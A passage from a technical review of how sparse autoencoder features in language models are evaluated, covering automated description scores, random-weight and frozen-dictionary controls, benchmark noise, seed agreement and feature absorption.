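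Huang and colleagues used the descriptions themselves to find test cases. They sampled 300 neurons from the top 0.6%, whose descriptions had scored at least 0.8. For each neuron, they had GPT-3.5 list 20 words or phrases that fit the description and put them into sentences. If the neuron was inactive on one of these phrases, that was a false positive. To find false negatives, they collected text that activated the neuron and had GPT-3.5 judge whether it fit the description.

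On average, the neurons were active on 64% of the phrases that fit their descriptions (*precision*), and the descriptions covered 50% of the text that activated the neurons (*recall*). The *F1 score*, which combines the two and is 1 for a perfect description, was 0.56. For example, a neuron described as "days of the week" responded in a sentence about Wednesday but not in one about Thursday, and it also responded in a sentence about the Declaration of Independence. The simulation score was almost uncorrelated with F1 across these 300 neurons (−0.1), but their simulation scores all fell in a narrow, high range, which would weaken any correlation.

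Huang and colleagues also tested whether the descriptions identified neurons that the model uses. They grouped neurons with similar descriptions, such as those for locations, and copied their values from one prompt to another in tasks like naming a country's capital. On most tasks, this changed the answer in the expected way about as often as copying randomly chosen neurons did. Neurons described as representing numbers did somewhat better than random ones. Neurons selected because their activity tracked the relevant words had much larger effects, so the layers contained neurons that affected the answers, but the descriptions identified them poorly.

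These results concern neurons, many of which are polysemantic and so hard to describe in a phrase. SAE features may well do better, but the weakness of the simulation score comes from how passages are sampled and would affect SAE features in the same way.

### Features that account for most of the activity

A dictionary's average score usually counts every feature equally, even though some are active far more often and more strongly than others. Zhang and Wang object to this because they want features to serve as the basic terms of an explanation, or *atomic interpretable units*. If a feature that accounts for much of the activity is hard to interpret, many explanations will suffer. Ideally, features and concepts would match one to one, with few features active at a time. This gives five criteria:

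| Criterion | Requirement | How Zhang and Wang measure it |
|---|---|---|
| Non-redundancy | No two features represent the same concept | Similarity of decoder directions |
| Completeness | Every concept has a feature | Reconstruction error |
| Monosemanticity | No feature mixes several concepts | Ranking test (below) |
| No dead units | Every feature is sometimes active | How often each feature is active |
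| Sparsity per input | Few features are active on one input | Number of active features |

Some of these requirements closely resemble older disentanglement scores. Monosemanticity corresponds to disentanglement in the DCI framework, and non-redundancy corresponds to DCI completeness. Completeness in the table is a different requirement, and reconstruction error measures it poorly because a dictionary can reconstruct activations well with features that match no concept.

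The *dominance* of feature $i$ on input $x$ is its share of the total activation:

$$\rho_i(x) = \frac{|f_i(x)|}{\sum_j |f_j(x)|}.$$

If three features are active with values of 6, 3 and 1, their dominances are 60%, 30% and 10%. Across the SAEs that Zhang and Wang examined, which had thousands of features each, the ten most frequently active features typically made up 7.8% of the activation on an input, and in some SAEs more than 30%.

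*Dominance-Aware Monosemanticity Evaluation* (DAME) sorts features into quarters by average dominance and samples 20 from each. A language model describes each feature in at most 15 words, based on the 20 passages that activate it most strongly. A judge then uses the description to rank three other passages, which have high, middle and low activations. A feature's score is the share of rankings that are completely correct, and random guessing would get one in six right. Sampling features and grouping results by dominance keep the many rarely active features from hiding problems in the dominant ones, though dominance doesn't directly enter a feature's score.

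Ranking examples by expected response tests whether a description captures how strongly a feature responds. For 80 synthetic features, Zhang and Wang compared the correct description with one that swapped the high and middle cases. DAME rated the correct description higher for all 80, while yes-or-no scores did so for at most 22.

Across more than 600 SAEs, the most dominant quarter of features scored 61.8% on average and the rest scored 64.1%. The gap was small but appeared in 65% of the SAEs. It was largest for BatchTopK (a variant of TopK) and TopK autoencoders, at 5.9 and 5.1 percentage points. Gated and JumpReLU autoencoders showed no significant gap. Zhang and Wang think this may be because the settings used for these autoencoders left many latents active.

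DAME bases its descriptions on the strongest activations, which might disadvantage dominant features if they respond to a wider range of text. The gap remained on average when Zhang and Wang allowed longer descriptions, compared features that were active about equally often, or used other language models. They also trained 210 SAEs on synthetic data, where no language model was needed as a judge, and found that dominant features were less likely to stay within a single known concept. These checks make it fairly likely that the difference is real, but it is too small to predict whether a particular feature is readable.

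Dominant features were also more redundant. Zhang and Wang count two features as redundant if the cosine similarity of their decoder directions is at least 0.7. In the median SAE, features in the most dominant quarter had 1.64 times as many redundant partners as the average active feature.

Some of these pairs show what they call *feature sharding*, in which two features are active in different contexts but add nearly the same direction to the activations. In an SAE for Pythia-160M, one feature responds to "the" and another to possessives such as "whose". In a sample, the first was active 316 times and the second 57 times, but they were active together only seven times. Yet in a set of test prompts, adding either decoder direction raised the model's score for the word "aim" by a similar amount (0.56 and 0.61 on average). Good descriptions of when each feature is active would give a reader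 no reason to suspect that the two have much the same effect.

Zhang and Wang describe dominant features as those that contribute most to the model's computation. Dominance measures a feature's share of the SAE's activation, but a large activation may have little effect on the model's output, so dominance alone can't show that a feature contributes most.

### Finding the source of a failure

A low score may mean that the feature has no coherent pattern, or that the explainer missed a real one. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) built a tool in *DECODE* to help people distinguish these cases, and tried it on an SAE with 16,384 features, trained on the language model Gemma-2-9B. Three language models described each feature, and each description had three scores, including detection and fuzzing. Three experts each spent about two hours inspecting features, and a classifier extended their judgements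 to the rest.

| Diagnosis | Source of the failure | Number of features, by expert |
|---|---|---|
| Well explained | None | 7,319 to 8,403 |
| Noisy activation, with no coherent pattern | SAE | 7,123 to 7,613 |
| Missed syntax, such as a shared word beginning | Explainer | 70 to 1,187 |
| Missed context, such as a shared topic | Explainer | 243 to 731 |
| Incoherent splitting | SAE | 18 to 57 |

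In *incoherent splitting*, two features divide a concept along an arbitrary line. For example, one feature responded to words that start with "sta", such as "station", "static" and "Stanford". It seemed to cover all such words except "state", which had its own feature. Both features had accurate descriptions, so no score for a single feature could have revealed the problem. One expert noticed it only by reading the two sets of examples side by side.

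The totals are rough, because each expert labelled only about 90 to 100 features by hand. To check the labels, one member of the team, with help from a language model, diagnosed the 233 features that at least one expert had labelled. The average F1 score over the five categories was 0.60 to 0.65 for the experts' labels but only 0.23 to 0.29 for the classifier's. The features in this check were harder than usual, since the tool had directed the experts to ambiguous cases. Even so, we can't reliably use the table to diagnose any one feature.

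There is better evidence that noisy activation is more common than explainer failures. In each expert's hand-labelled features, it was more than twice as common as the two kinds of explainer failure combined. If this holds more widely, better descriptions would fix only a minority of the failures, and researchers would need to improve the SAE to fix the rest.

Kim and colleagues also tried sorting the features without an expert, using fixed thresholds on their scores and similarities. This method identified only 10% of the noisy features in the reference set and labelled 58% of them "well explained". The experts identified 67% to 87%. A feature can therefore pass the automated tests even when a person reading its examples finds no coherent pattern.

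### Readable to a machine or to a person?

Paulo and colleagues tested whether their automated scores agree with human judgement. They had people rate how well descriptions matched passages, on a scale from "not related" to a full description of the active tokens. The ratings covered 81 features and 700 passages. Their rank correlation with the automated scores was 0.69 for fuzzing, 0.60 for simulation and 0.59 for detection. Two scores that take less compute, one of them based on text similarity, correlated with the ratings at only about 0.3.

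The better automated scores are useful for ranking descriptions, but they leave plenty of room for disagreement about individual features. The raters also had an easier task than the scorer, because they could see which tokens were active in a passage when they judged a description against it. A closer comparison would give people only the description and ask them to do the detection task.

A description can help a scorer but tell a person very little. Paulo and colleagues list a feature whose description covers proper and common nouns for people, places, ideas or concepts, which includes nearly every noun. The description still scored 0.68 for detection, well above the 0.5 expected by chance. Huang and colleagues found the phrase "related to" in more than 30% of the GPT-4 descriptions, and ask whether "pizza and related food items" includes all Italian food or just the ingredients of a pizza.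 They suggest that a programming language might be a better medium. This would remove the ambiguity, but only people with the right training could read the descriptions.

The score also depends on which model does the scoring. Smaller scorers gave lower scores to the same kinds of descriptions, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave higher simulation scores than Llama. Marconato and colleagues made a similar point about the doctor and the patient. A capable scorer might understand a technical description that most people would not.

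A low score doesn't prove that a feature is unreadable. The explainer in Paulo and colleagues' pipeline receives only 32 tokens at a time, so it is likely to miss patterns that extend over longer passages. Other features are easier to describe by their effects. One feature in Gemma-2-9B makes the model produce words associated with reputation, but the contexts that activate it have no simple description, and its detection score was 0.6. Paulo and colleagues therefore added an *intervention score*, which measures how much a scorer raises the probability of a description after reading text generated with the feature turned up. Features with low fuzzing scores tended to have slightly higher intervention scores.

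People can also be influenced by the descriptions they are supposed to check. One expert in Kim and colleagues' study looked at the examples only after reading the phrases that the three explainers agreed on, and later reversed three judgements. The two who looked at the examples first did not have this problem.

### Words the model is disposed to produce

So far, another model has supplied the words. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), a study from Anthropic, instead looks for representations that the model itself is ready to put into words. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* introduces the *Jacobian lens*, which estimates how a small change to an activation would affect the words the model produces, now or later. Let $h_{\ell,t}$ be the activation vector at layer $\ell$ and token position $t$. The lens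 averages its effect on the final layer over many prompts, and over all positions $t'$ from $t$ onwards:

$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right].$$

Multiplying an activation by $J_\ell$ and then applying the model's output step gives a score for every token in the vocabulary. The highest-scoring tokens serve as a description of the activation. Averaging over prompts matters because an activation might lead to a word in one prompt for reasons specific to that prompt. Each token also gets its own direction in the layer, and the Anthropic team calls the set of activations that can be built from a few of these directions the *J-space*.

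Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary of the study, describes a prompt asking for the number of legs on the animal that spins webs. The word "spider" is in neither the prompt nor the answer, but it appears in the lens's output. When the researchers replaced the "spider" direction with the one for "ant", the model answered 6 instead of 8. The lens selects directions for their effect on what the model says, so it would be unsurprising if the edit just made the model say "ant". The change from 8 to 6 is better evidence because it shows that a later step of the computation used the concept.

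By this standard, most of a model's activity is not readable. Anthropic reports that the J-space contains only a few dozen concepts at a time and makes up under 10% of the activity, and that most of the model's features lie outside it. When the researchers removed the J-space's contents, Claude still wrote fluently and classified sentiment about as well as before, but its performance on multi-step reasoning fell to almost zero.

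A person may still be able to describe features outside the J-space. Anthropic's researchers gave Claude a Spanish passage and replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the J-space. Claude then said the language was French and, when asked for a famous author who wrote in it, named Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez. But when asked to continue the passage, it wrote in Spanish. Some other part of its activity must still have represented the language, and a person who found that part could presumably label it "Spanish".

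In its basic form, the lens finds only concepts that correspond to a single token, and its output is mostly uninterpretable in roughly the first third of the layers. If the lens doesn't find a concept, that is therefore weak evidence that the model can't put the concept into words, and even weaker evidence that a person can't.

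## Can the tests tell a good set of features from a random one?

A readability score of 90% is often better compared with the score of a *null control*, a random network or dictionary that goes through the same test, than with the 50% that guessing might give. Suppose 90% of the latents in a trained dictionary pass. If only 10% of the latents in a random dictionary pass, then passing multiplies the odds that a latent came from the trained dictionary by nine. If 85% pass, it multiplies those odds by just 1.06, so passing is almost no evidence that training found anything.

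In the control described earlier, Bolukbasi and colleagues' annotators found patterns in random directions about as often as in BERT's neurons. For SAEs, researchers can randomise the language model's weights to check whether a score depends on what the model learned, or the SAE's weights to check whether it depends on what the SAE learned.

### Language models with random weights

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, randomised the language model. They trained TopK autoencoders on the residual streams of Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. Each dictionary had 64 times as many latents as the layer had dimensions, with 32 active at a time. They compared five versions of each model:

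- the trained model
- the model as it was before any training
- the trained model with all its weights replaced by random numbers that have the same mean and variance
- the same randomised model, but with the trained *embeddings* (the vectors that represent each token) left in place
- a control, in which the trained model receives fresh random noise in place of every token's embedding

A language model described 100 latents from each SAE and then used the descriptions in the fuzzing test. The random models scored much closer to the trained model than to the noise control, which was near chance. The gap between trained and random models was wider in the smallest models. This fits an earlier result by Bricken and colleagues, whose automated scores did separate a trained one-layer transformer from a random one.

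A random network can score well because it is a fixed function of its input. The token "Paris" always enters as the same vector, and the random layers turn it into something fairly consistent, so a latent can learn to respond to "Paris" and be easy to describe. The noise control removes this consistency, so the readable latents disappear.

The simplest case is a single layer that multiplies its input by a random matrix $W$. If the input is a sparse sum of directions, $x = Dz$, then the output is

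$$Wx = (WD)z,$$

which is the same sparse sum along new directions. Heap and colleagues also found in toy experiments that random nonlinear layers can make their inputs look sparser than they were. They leave open which effect matters more.

The latents of trained and random models did differ in a way that the readability scores missed. Let $p_t$ be the share of a latent's activation that falls on token $t$. The entropy $-\sum_t p_t \log_2 p_t$ is 0 if the latent responds to a single token, and 3 bits if it responds equally to eight. In trained models the entropy rose from layer to layer, as we'd expect if later layers represent more abstract things. In random models it was generally lower and didn't rise.

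Heap and colleagues conclude that a high average score isn't enough to show that the latents reflect learned computation, but they do not conclude that SAEs fail on trained models. I think it still makes sense to call latents readable, since a latent for "Paris" is readable whatever network it came from, but being readable doesn't show that the model learned it. The experiment covers one family of language models, and earlier work on chess found that SAEs extracted considerably more structure from trained transformers than from random ones.

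### Recovering features that are known

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, first tested SAEs on artificial activations. They drew 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space to serve as features. They made each activation vector by adding up about 20 randomly chosen features, each with a random strength. The SAEs had 3,200 latents, with about 20 active at a time, matching the data.

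When all features were equally common, BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka autoencoders explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the features, while TopK recovered 99.9% of them. For BatchTopK, only three of the 3,200 true directions had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with any decoder direction.

In a second version, some features were much more common than others, as in real dictionaries. All four types explained about 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the features and the other three recovered 7–9%, nearly all of them among the most common.

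The second result is less surprising given how much the features' frequencies varied. They ranged from about three in a million to six in a hundred, spread evenly on a logarithmic scale. The most common 7% of features therefore produce half of all the activity, the most common 9% produce 59%, and the most common 43% produce about 99%. An SAE that learned only the most common 9% would explain much of the variance. A count of features is the right measure if we care about rare concepts, but it makes the SAEs look worse than a count weighted by activity would.

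Differences in frequency can't explain the first result, because every feature was equally common. In that experiment, three types of SAE found a different set of directions that reconstructed the data moderately well. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that TopK did better because it limits the number of active latents on every input, which allows fewer alternative solutions.

They also argue that real activations would be harder, because real features are correlated, but in one respect their artificial data are harder. Sparse recovery with $k$ of $m$ features active needs a number of dimensions proportional to $k\log(m/k)$. For the artificial data, that expression is $20\ln 160 \approx 102$, and there are only 100 dimensions. For the SAEs they trained on a real model, with 73,728 latents and 160 active, it is about 980, and there are 2,304 dimensions. Still, TopK's near-perfect score shows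 that the equal-frequency problem was solvable, so the other three methods' lower scores can't be blamed on the data alone. TopK also came closest to the true directions on a separate synthetic benchmark with correlated features.

### Dictionaries with frozen parts

Nobody knows the true features of a real model, so Korznikov and colleagues compared trained SAEs with SAEs in which part of the dictionary stays random:

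- *Frozen decoder:* the decoder directions keep their random starting values, and only the encoder learns.
- *Soft-frozen decoder:* each decoder direction can move, but its cosine similarity with its starting direction must stay at or above 0.8.
- *Frozen encoder:* the encoder directions stay random, while the activation thresholds and the decoder learn.

All of these were trained on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. The table shows results for BatchTopK autoencoders with 160 active latents. Probing uses the best one or five latents for a concept, and editing is measured by the RAVEL disentanglement score.

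| Dictionary | Explained variance | Probing, one latent | Probing, five latents | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

On the readability test, where guessing gives 0.5, the frozen baselines scored 0.87 and the trained SAE scored 0.90. No single baseline matched the trained SAE on every test. The abstract says that the baselines "match" trained SAEs on readability, probing (0.69 against 0.72) and editing (0.73 against 0.72), but the probing figure comes from the frozen decoder and the editing figure from the soft-frozen one.

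Saying that the baselines "match" the trained SAE also overstates the statistical evidence. Korznikov and colleagues made 30 comparisons per test, across two language models and several baselines, with three training runs for each dictionary. The trained SAE was significantly better in all 30 comparisons for explained variance, 21 for one-latent probing and 20 for editing. With only three runs per dictionary, a nonsignificant result is weak evidence that there is no difference.

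The editing scores were also close at layer 19 of Gemma-2-2B and in Llama-3-8B, but there every dictionary, including the trained ones, scored between 0.48 and 0.54. An edit that does nothing would score about 0.5, so we can't tell from these results whether random features work as well for editing as trained ones. At layer 12, where editing worked, completely freezing the decoder removed most of the advantage over 0.5.

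### What the frozen dictionaries still learn

A frozen decoder leaves the encoder free to learn when each latent should be active. Readability and probing scores depend only on that.

Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, took a public SAE for layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B and shuffled the decoder directions among its latents, so that each latent was active on the same inputs as before but added some other latent's direction. A separate control had random weights throughout and about the same number of active latents.

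| Test | Trained | Decoder shuffled | All weights random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probing, five latents | 0.858 | 0.857 | 0.744 |
| Automated readability | 0.790 | 0.790 | 0.694 |
| Editing (RAVEL) | 0.697 | 0.290 | 0.291 |

Shuffling made no difference to probing or readability, so a frozen decoder is not a null control for either. The frozen encoder does serve as a null control, and it did worse, with only about 30% of its latents scoring above 0.7 for readability. Still, the fully random SAE's probing score is worryingly high. If guessing gives 0.5, the random SAE achieved about two thirds of the trained SAE's advantage over guessing. With thousands of latents to choose from, some will track almost any concept fairly well.

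The soft-frozen decoder also has more freedom than "soft-frozen" suggests. Write the final direction as

$$d = 0.8\,d_0 + 0.6\,g,$$

where $d_0$ is the random start and $g$ is any perpendicular direction of length 1. The squared length is $0.64 + 0.36$, so up to 36% of it is free to change. Two random directions in 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.02, whereas this latent can reach 0.6 with almost any concept direction. Latents can also combine. If ten equally active latents all lean towards $g$, their random parts mostly cancel, and the sum has a cosine similarity of about 0.92 with $g$.

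Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the chance of a given true feature lying within reach of any soft-frozen latent, at a cosine similarity of 0.8 or more, is below $10^{-315}$. This doesn't rule out a useful latent at 0.6, or a useful group of them.

The paper's ablation measures the effect of letting the decoder change during training. The last row is the fully frozen decoder with the same kind of random start.

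| Minimum cosine with the start | Squared length free to change | Explained variance | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 36% | 0.785 | 0.728 |
| 0.90 | 19% | 0.734 | 0.712 |
| 0.95 | 10% | 0.691 | 0.681 |
| 1.00 | 0% | 0.430 | 0.562 |

The paper takes the small changes in the first three rows as a sign that editing scores are insensitive to the constraint. The editing score varies by about 0.03 to 0.05 between training runs, so those rows are hard to tell apart. I'd put more weight on the last step, where the drop to 0.562 is larger than that variation. A little learning in the decoder seems to raise the editing score considerably.

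So the experiment supports Korznikov and colleagues' conclusion that passing the current tests isn't enough to show that a set of features is meaningful. They describe it as a critique of evaluation methods, not a verdict on SAEs. The experiment does not show that learned directions are no better than random ones.

### Two more scores from SAEBench

Most of these tests come from SAEBench, which also includes two scores based on removing latents, which Chanin's audit singles out.

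*Spurious correlation removal* (SCR) starts with a probe that has learned the wrong thing. Suppose we train a probe to recognise doctors, but every doctor in the training data is a man and everyone else is a woman. The probe can succeed by detecting gender. We then set to zero the $N$ latents most associated with gender and test the probe on balanced data. If $A$ stands for accuracy on those data, the score is

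$$\text{SCR} = \frac{A_{\text{after removal}} - A_{\text{biased}}}{A_{\text{unbiased}} - A_{\text{biased}}},$$

where $A_{\text{unbiased}}$ is the accuracy of a probe trained on balanced data. If removal raises accuracy from 0.65 to 0.75 and the unbiased probe gets 0.95, the score is 1/3.

*Targeted probe perturbation* (TPP) zeroes the $N$ latents most relevant to one class's probe, then takes the drop in that probe's accuracy minus the average drop for the other classes' probes. The TPP score is the average of this difference over all classes. With four professions, if the nurse probe loses 0.30 in accuracy and the other three lose 0.06 on average, the difference for nurses is 0.24.

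Both scores are sensible ways to measure separation. In Chanin's controls, they fell to roughly zero when the decoder was shuffled or the weights were random, so they pass the null test. A score can pass that test and still rank non-random SAEs poorly.

### Auditing the scores

Chanin first ran each test five times, with different random seeds, on the same SAE with about 65,000 latents, so any spread in the results is noise. If $s$ is the standard deviation over the five runs, the scores of two SAEs, each tested once, must differ by about $3.93s$ before we can trust the difference at the 95% level.

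| Score | Mean | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|
| Probing, one latent, 113 data sets | 0.763 | 0.004 |
| RAVEL disentanglement | 0.706 | 0.004 |
| Automated readability | 0.839 | 0.016 |
| SCR, 10 latents removed | 0.174 | 0.031 |
| Probing, one latent, 5 data sets | 0.722 | 0.035 |
| TPP, 50 latents removed | 0.094 | 0.083 |

Two SAEs would have to differ by almost the whole TPP score for the test to tell them apart reliably. The standard probing test, with five data sets, can't reliably detect a gap of 0.03 in a single run, which is the difference between 0.69 and 0.72 in Korznikov and colleagues' main comparison.

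Chanin then saved 28 checkpoints of each of four SAEs during training. TPP fell during training for all four whenever the test removed 50 or more latents, and SCR fell for both BatchTopK SAEs even when the test removed the usual ten. Chanin treats this as a clear fault in the scores, because a trained SAE should beat an undertrained one. I'm less sure, because the falling scores might be correct. Training rewards reconstruction and sparsity, and Korznikov and colleagues showed with artificial data that an SAE can do reasonably well on both without finding the right features.

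Data with known features can answer this question, at least for artificial activations. Chanin used SynthSAEBench, a synthetic benchmark with 16,384 features created by Chanin and Garriga-Alonso. Many of the features form trees, in which a feature can be active only if its parent is. Chanin trained 35 SAEs with 4,096 latents each and measured their true quality by matching decoder directions to feature directions. This is much like computing the mean correlation coefficient, but with cosine similarities instead of correlations. The table gives the rank correlation between each score and this quality.

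| Score | Fewest latents tested | Most latents tested |
|---|---|---|
| Probing for one feature (1 or 16 latents) | +0.70 | +0.49 |
| TPP (10 or 500 removed) | −0.03 | +0.60 |
| SCR (10 or 500 removed) | +0.65 | −0.64 |

With 500 latents removed, better SAEs got worse SCR scores. Even with ten removed, a perfect dictionary, built from the true features, scored lower than 11 of the 35 trained SAEs. This is probably because a perfect dictionary stores the unwanted concept in one or two latents, so removing those fixes the probe, and removing more either has no effect or does damage. At the usual setting, TPP scores were unrelated to quality for common features, but had a correlation of +0.42 with quality for features too rare for the dictionaries to be expected to learn.

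So the scores seem to be at fault here, and Chanin recommends against using either. This weakens the earlier finding that Matryoshka autoencoders do best on TPP. Probing did better, but at its usual setting almost every trained SAE scored above 0.99 on single features, which makes good ones hard to rank. Automated readability and RAVEL need real language, so this benchmark can't validate them.

Finally, Chanin compared four Matryoshka autoencoders that differed in one training setting, each trained three times. Chanin split each score's variance into differences between the four values of that setting, between runs with the same value, and between checkpoints of the same run. In simulations with pure noise, the setting accounted for more than 20% of the variance in fewer than 1 in 1,000 trials.

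Only seven of 34 scores passed that mark. Four are basic scores, such as reconstruction error and the share of latents that are ever active, which don't measure separation or readability. The other three were RAVEL disentanglement and the 113-data-set version of probing with one latent and with five. SCR at its usual setting gave a different winner in each of the three runs.

The count of seven is a bit harsh, because 14 of the 34 scores come from SCR and TPP, each measured at seven settings. The four autoencoders may also have been about equally good at whatever some of the other scores measure. But researchers often choose between designs based on differences this small, and for most of these scores, a single run isn't enough to justify that choice.

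### A minimal protocol

The 113-data-set probing test came out best overall, with RAVEL disentanglement also low in noise. Neither is enough alone. Probing ignores the decoder, and RAVEL covers only a few kinds of facts. Korznikov and colleagues recommend training all three frozen baselines on the same data and with the same settings as a new SAE, using several seeds where possible, and reading the gaps test by test instead of as one verdict. With Chanin's results and those of Heap and colleagues, I'd extend that to the following:

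1. Match the control to the claim. For readability or probing, randomise the encoder. For editing, randomise the decoder completely. To claim that the language model learned the features, randomise the language model.
2. Include an SAE with all its weights random and the same number of active latents, and report its score next to the trained one.
3. Repeat both the training and the test with several seeds, and report the gap alongside the spread.
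4. Check the score itself on synthetic data, where a perfect dictionary should come first.
5. For readability, report how many latents respond to only one or a few tokens, since those are easy to describe even in a random network.

Training frozen baselines is practical at research scale. Each SAE in Korznikov and colleagues' study took about 12 hours to train on one GPU, so three baselines add about a day and a half.

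## Do different training runs and dictionary sizes find the same features?

An SAE starts from random weights unrelated to the language model. If two SAEs learn different features from the same activations, at least some of those features depend on the starting weights as well as on the model. Agreement between runs is therefore evidence that features are real, but two runs can also learn the same wrong feature, and a real feature can appear in only one of them.

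Features can recur across training runs without being disentangled. Principal component analysis gives the same directions every time on the same data, even when they mix several factors. Similarly, if a sparsity penalty favours one latent for past-tense praise over separate latents for praise and the past tense, it may do so in every run. Features can also match because the runs started from the same initial weights. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) reports that every SAE in Gemma Scope, a public collection from Google DeepMind, used the same random seed, so matches between those SAEs may be partly due to the seed.

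Real features can also fail to reappear. If a layer represents a million features and each dictionary has 30,000 latents, two runs could find different features that are all real. The runs have to agree only if SAEs find the complete list of features, which is a stronger claim. Suppose the list is exactly as long as the dictionary, and each run finds a fraction $r$ of it. The two runs must then have at least $2r-1$ of the list in common, even if they miss entirely different features. So if they have only 42% in common, each has found at most 71% of the list.

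### Changing only the seed

The 42% figure comes from two SAEs that Paulo and Belrose trained on the language model Pythia-160M, using the output of its sixth feedforward layer (the part of a transformer block that contains its neurons). Both SAEs had 32,768 latents and were trained on the same eight billion tokens in the same order, and only their starting weights differed.

Latents have no fixed order, so comparing the two dictionaries requires first pairing their latents. Paulo and Belrose used the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest average cosine similarity. They ran it once on the encoder directions and once on the decoder directions. They counted a latent as shared if it had the same partner and a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 both times. In Llama 3 8B, the largest model they tested, only 30% of 131,000 latents were shared.

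The 0.7 threshold rules out chance matches, because two random directions in 768 dimensions typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.04. But it allows matches between directions up to about 45 degrees apart, so two matched latents are closely related but not necessarily the same feature. For example, the axes of Network A and Network B have a cosine similarity of $1/\sqrt2 \approx 0.707$, so a latent for sentiment in one run could match a latent that mixes sentiment with tense in another.

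With more runs, more latents have a partner in at least one other run, but the increase slows. After nine runs, about 35% of an average dictionary's latents had no partner in any of the others. These *orphans* tended to be harder to read than shared latents, though some had very accurate descriptions. One orphan responded to abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, and its description scored 0.865 for detection. The latent paired with it in the other SAE had a cosine similarity of only 0.10 and responded to something unrelated. So a readable feature may not reappear in another run, and any single dictionary probably misses many readable features.

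Agreement fell when the dictionary had more latents or when more were active at once, and rose with longer training. Agreement was higher for ReLU and Gated autoencoders, which have a sparsity penalty, than for TopK autoencoders. Paulo and Belrose trace the disagreement to the training loss, which has many local optima. They recommend treating a dictionary as a useful way to divide up the activations, not as a universal list of features.

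### Moving latents between dictionaries

*Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) compares dictionaries of different sizes. In the paper's terms, a set of features is *canonical* if it is unique, complete and *atomic*, meaning that no feature breaks down into smaller ones. The main experiments used eight SAEs, ranging from 768 to 98,304 latents, for one layer of GPT-2 Small.

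"Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis" tests whether a dictionary is complete by adding latents from a larger dictionary to it, a procedure called *stitching*. A latent is *novel* if adding it reduces the reconstruction error, because it supplies information the smaller dictionary lacked. If the error rises, the latent duplicates information already represented. It is then called a *reconstruction latent* and has to replace the similar latents in the smaller dictionary instead of joining them. Testing every combination would take too long, so the paper approximates this test by counting a latent as novel if its decoder direction has a cosine similarity below 0.7 with every direction in the smaller dictionary. For SAEs trained on Gemma 2 2B, a threshold of 0.4 best fitted the exploratory results.

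Of the 1,536 latents in one dictionary, 657 had no close match in a dictionary of 768. One of them responded to the phrase "make sure", and the nearest directions in the smaller dictionary had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3. Adding all 657 to the smaller dictionary reduced its error by almost 10%. This shows that the smaller dictionary is incomplete, but we would expect the same result if there were a true list of features too long to fit in it.

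Evidence that some latents are not atomic challenges the idea of canonical units more directly. Some latents in larger dictionaries resembled several latents in a smaller one. Leask and colleagues attribute this to the sparsity penalty, which can favour latents that combine concepts. In their example, a dictionary with separate latents for colours and shapes needs two active latents to represent a blue square, whereas a larger dictionary can use one.

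To break such combinations apart, Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE, a *meta-SAE*, on the decoder directions of the first. It had 2,304 latents and described each of the 49,152 directions with about four of them. The direction for Albert Einstein broke down into parts for scientists, famous people, Germany and astronomy, among others. A language model that saw descriptions of the parts picked the right latent out of five 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. The parts resembled the latents of an ordinary dictionary of similar size.

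But the meta-SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the directions. Some of the remaining 45% might be what distinguishes Einstein from other famous German scientists, in which case his latent isn't just a combination of broader ones. Related concepts might also have related directions even if the language model stored each one as a separate unit. The meta-SAE therefore shows that we can describe many directions in terms of broader ones, but not that the model builds them that way. Leask and colleagues are unsure whether canonical units exist, and suggest choosing the dictionary size that works best for the task.

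### Why "starts with S" can fall silent on "short"

In *feature splitting*, one latent in a small dictionary becomes several narrower latents in a larger one. Bricken and colleagues found a latent for base64 text, a way of writing data as letters and digits, that split into three: one for letters, one for digits and one for base64 that encodes ordinary characters. If the narrower latents cover the original concept neatly, a reader loses little except a single latent for the general concept.

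*Feature absorption* is harder to notice. A general latent survives but stops responding to some of the cases it should cover, because a more specific latent has taken them over. Suppose that the word "sun" produces the activation vector $d_S$, the direction for "starts with S", and "short" produces $d_S + d_{\text{short}}$. Both directions have length 1 and are perpendicular. A dictionary with two latents can store the information in two ways:

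| Directions in the dictionary | Values on "sun" | Values on "short" | Total on "short" |
|---|---|---|---|
| $d_S$ and $d_{\text{short}}$ | 1, 0 | 1, 1 | 2 |
| $d_S$ and $(d_S+d_{\text{short}})/\sqrt2$ | 1, 0 | 0, 1.41 | 1.41 |

Both dictionaries reconstruct both words perfectly, but the second row's dictionary needs only one active latent for "short", so its sparsity penalty is lower. An ordinary encoder can learn this solution. If the general latent has the encoder direction $d_S - d_{\text{short}}$, its activation is 1 on "sun" and $1 - 1 = 0$ on "short".

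A person who reads the examples would describe the general latent as "words that start with S" and wrongly predict that it responds to "short". In Kim and colleagues' study, an expert noticed a latent that responds to words that start with "sta" but not to "state", which looks like the same problem. Matching dictionaries between runs would not reliably reveal this problem either, because the absorbing direction has a cosine similarity of 0.707 with $d_{\text{short}}$.

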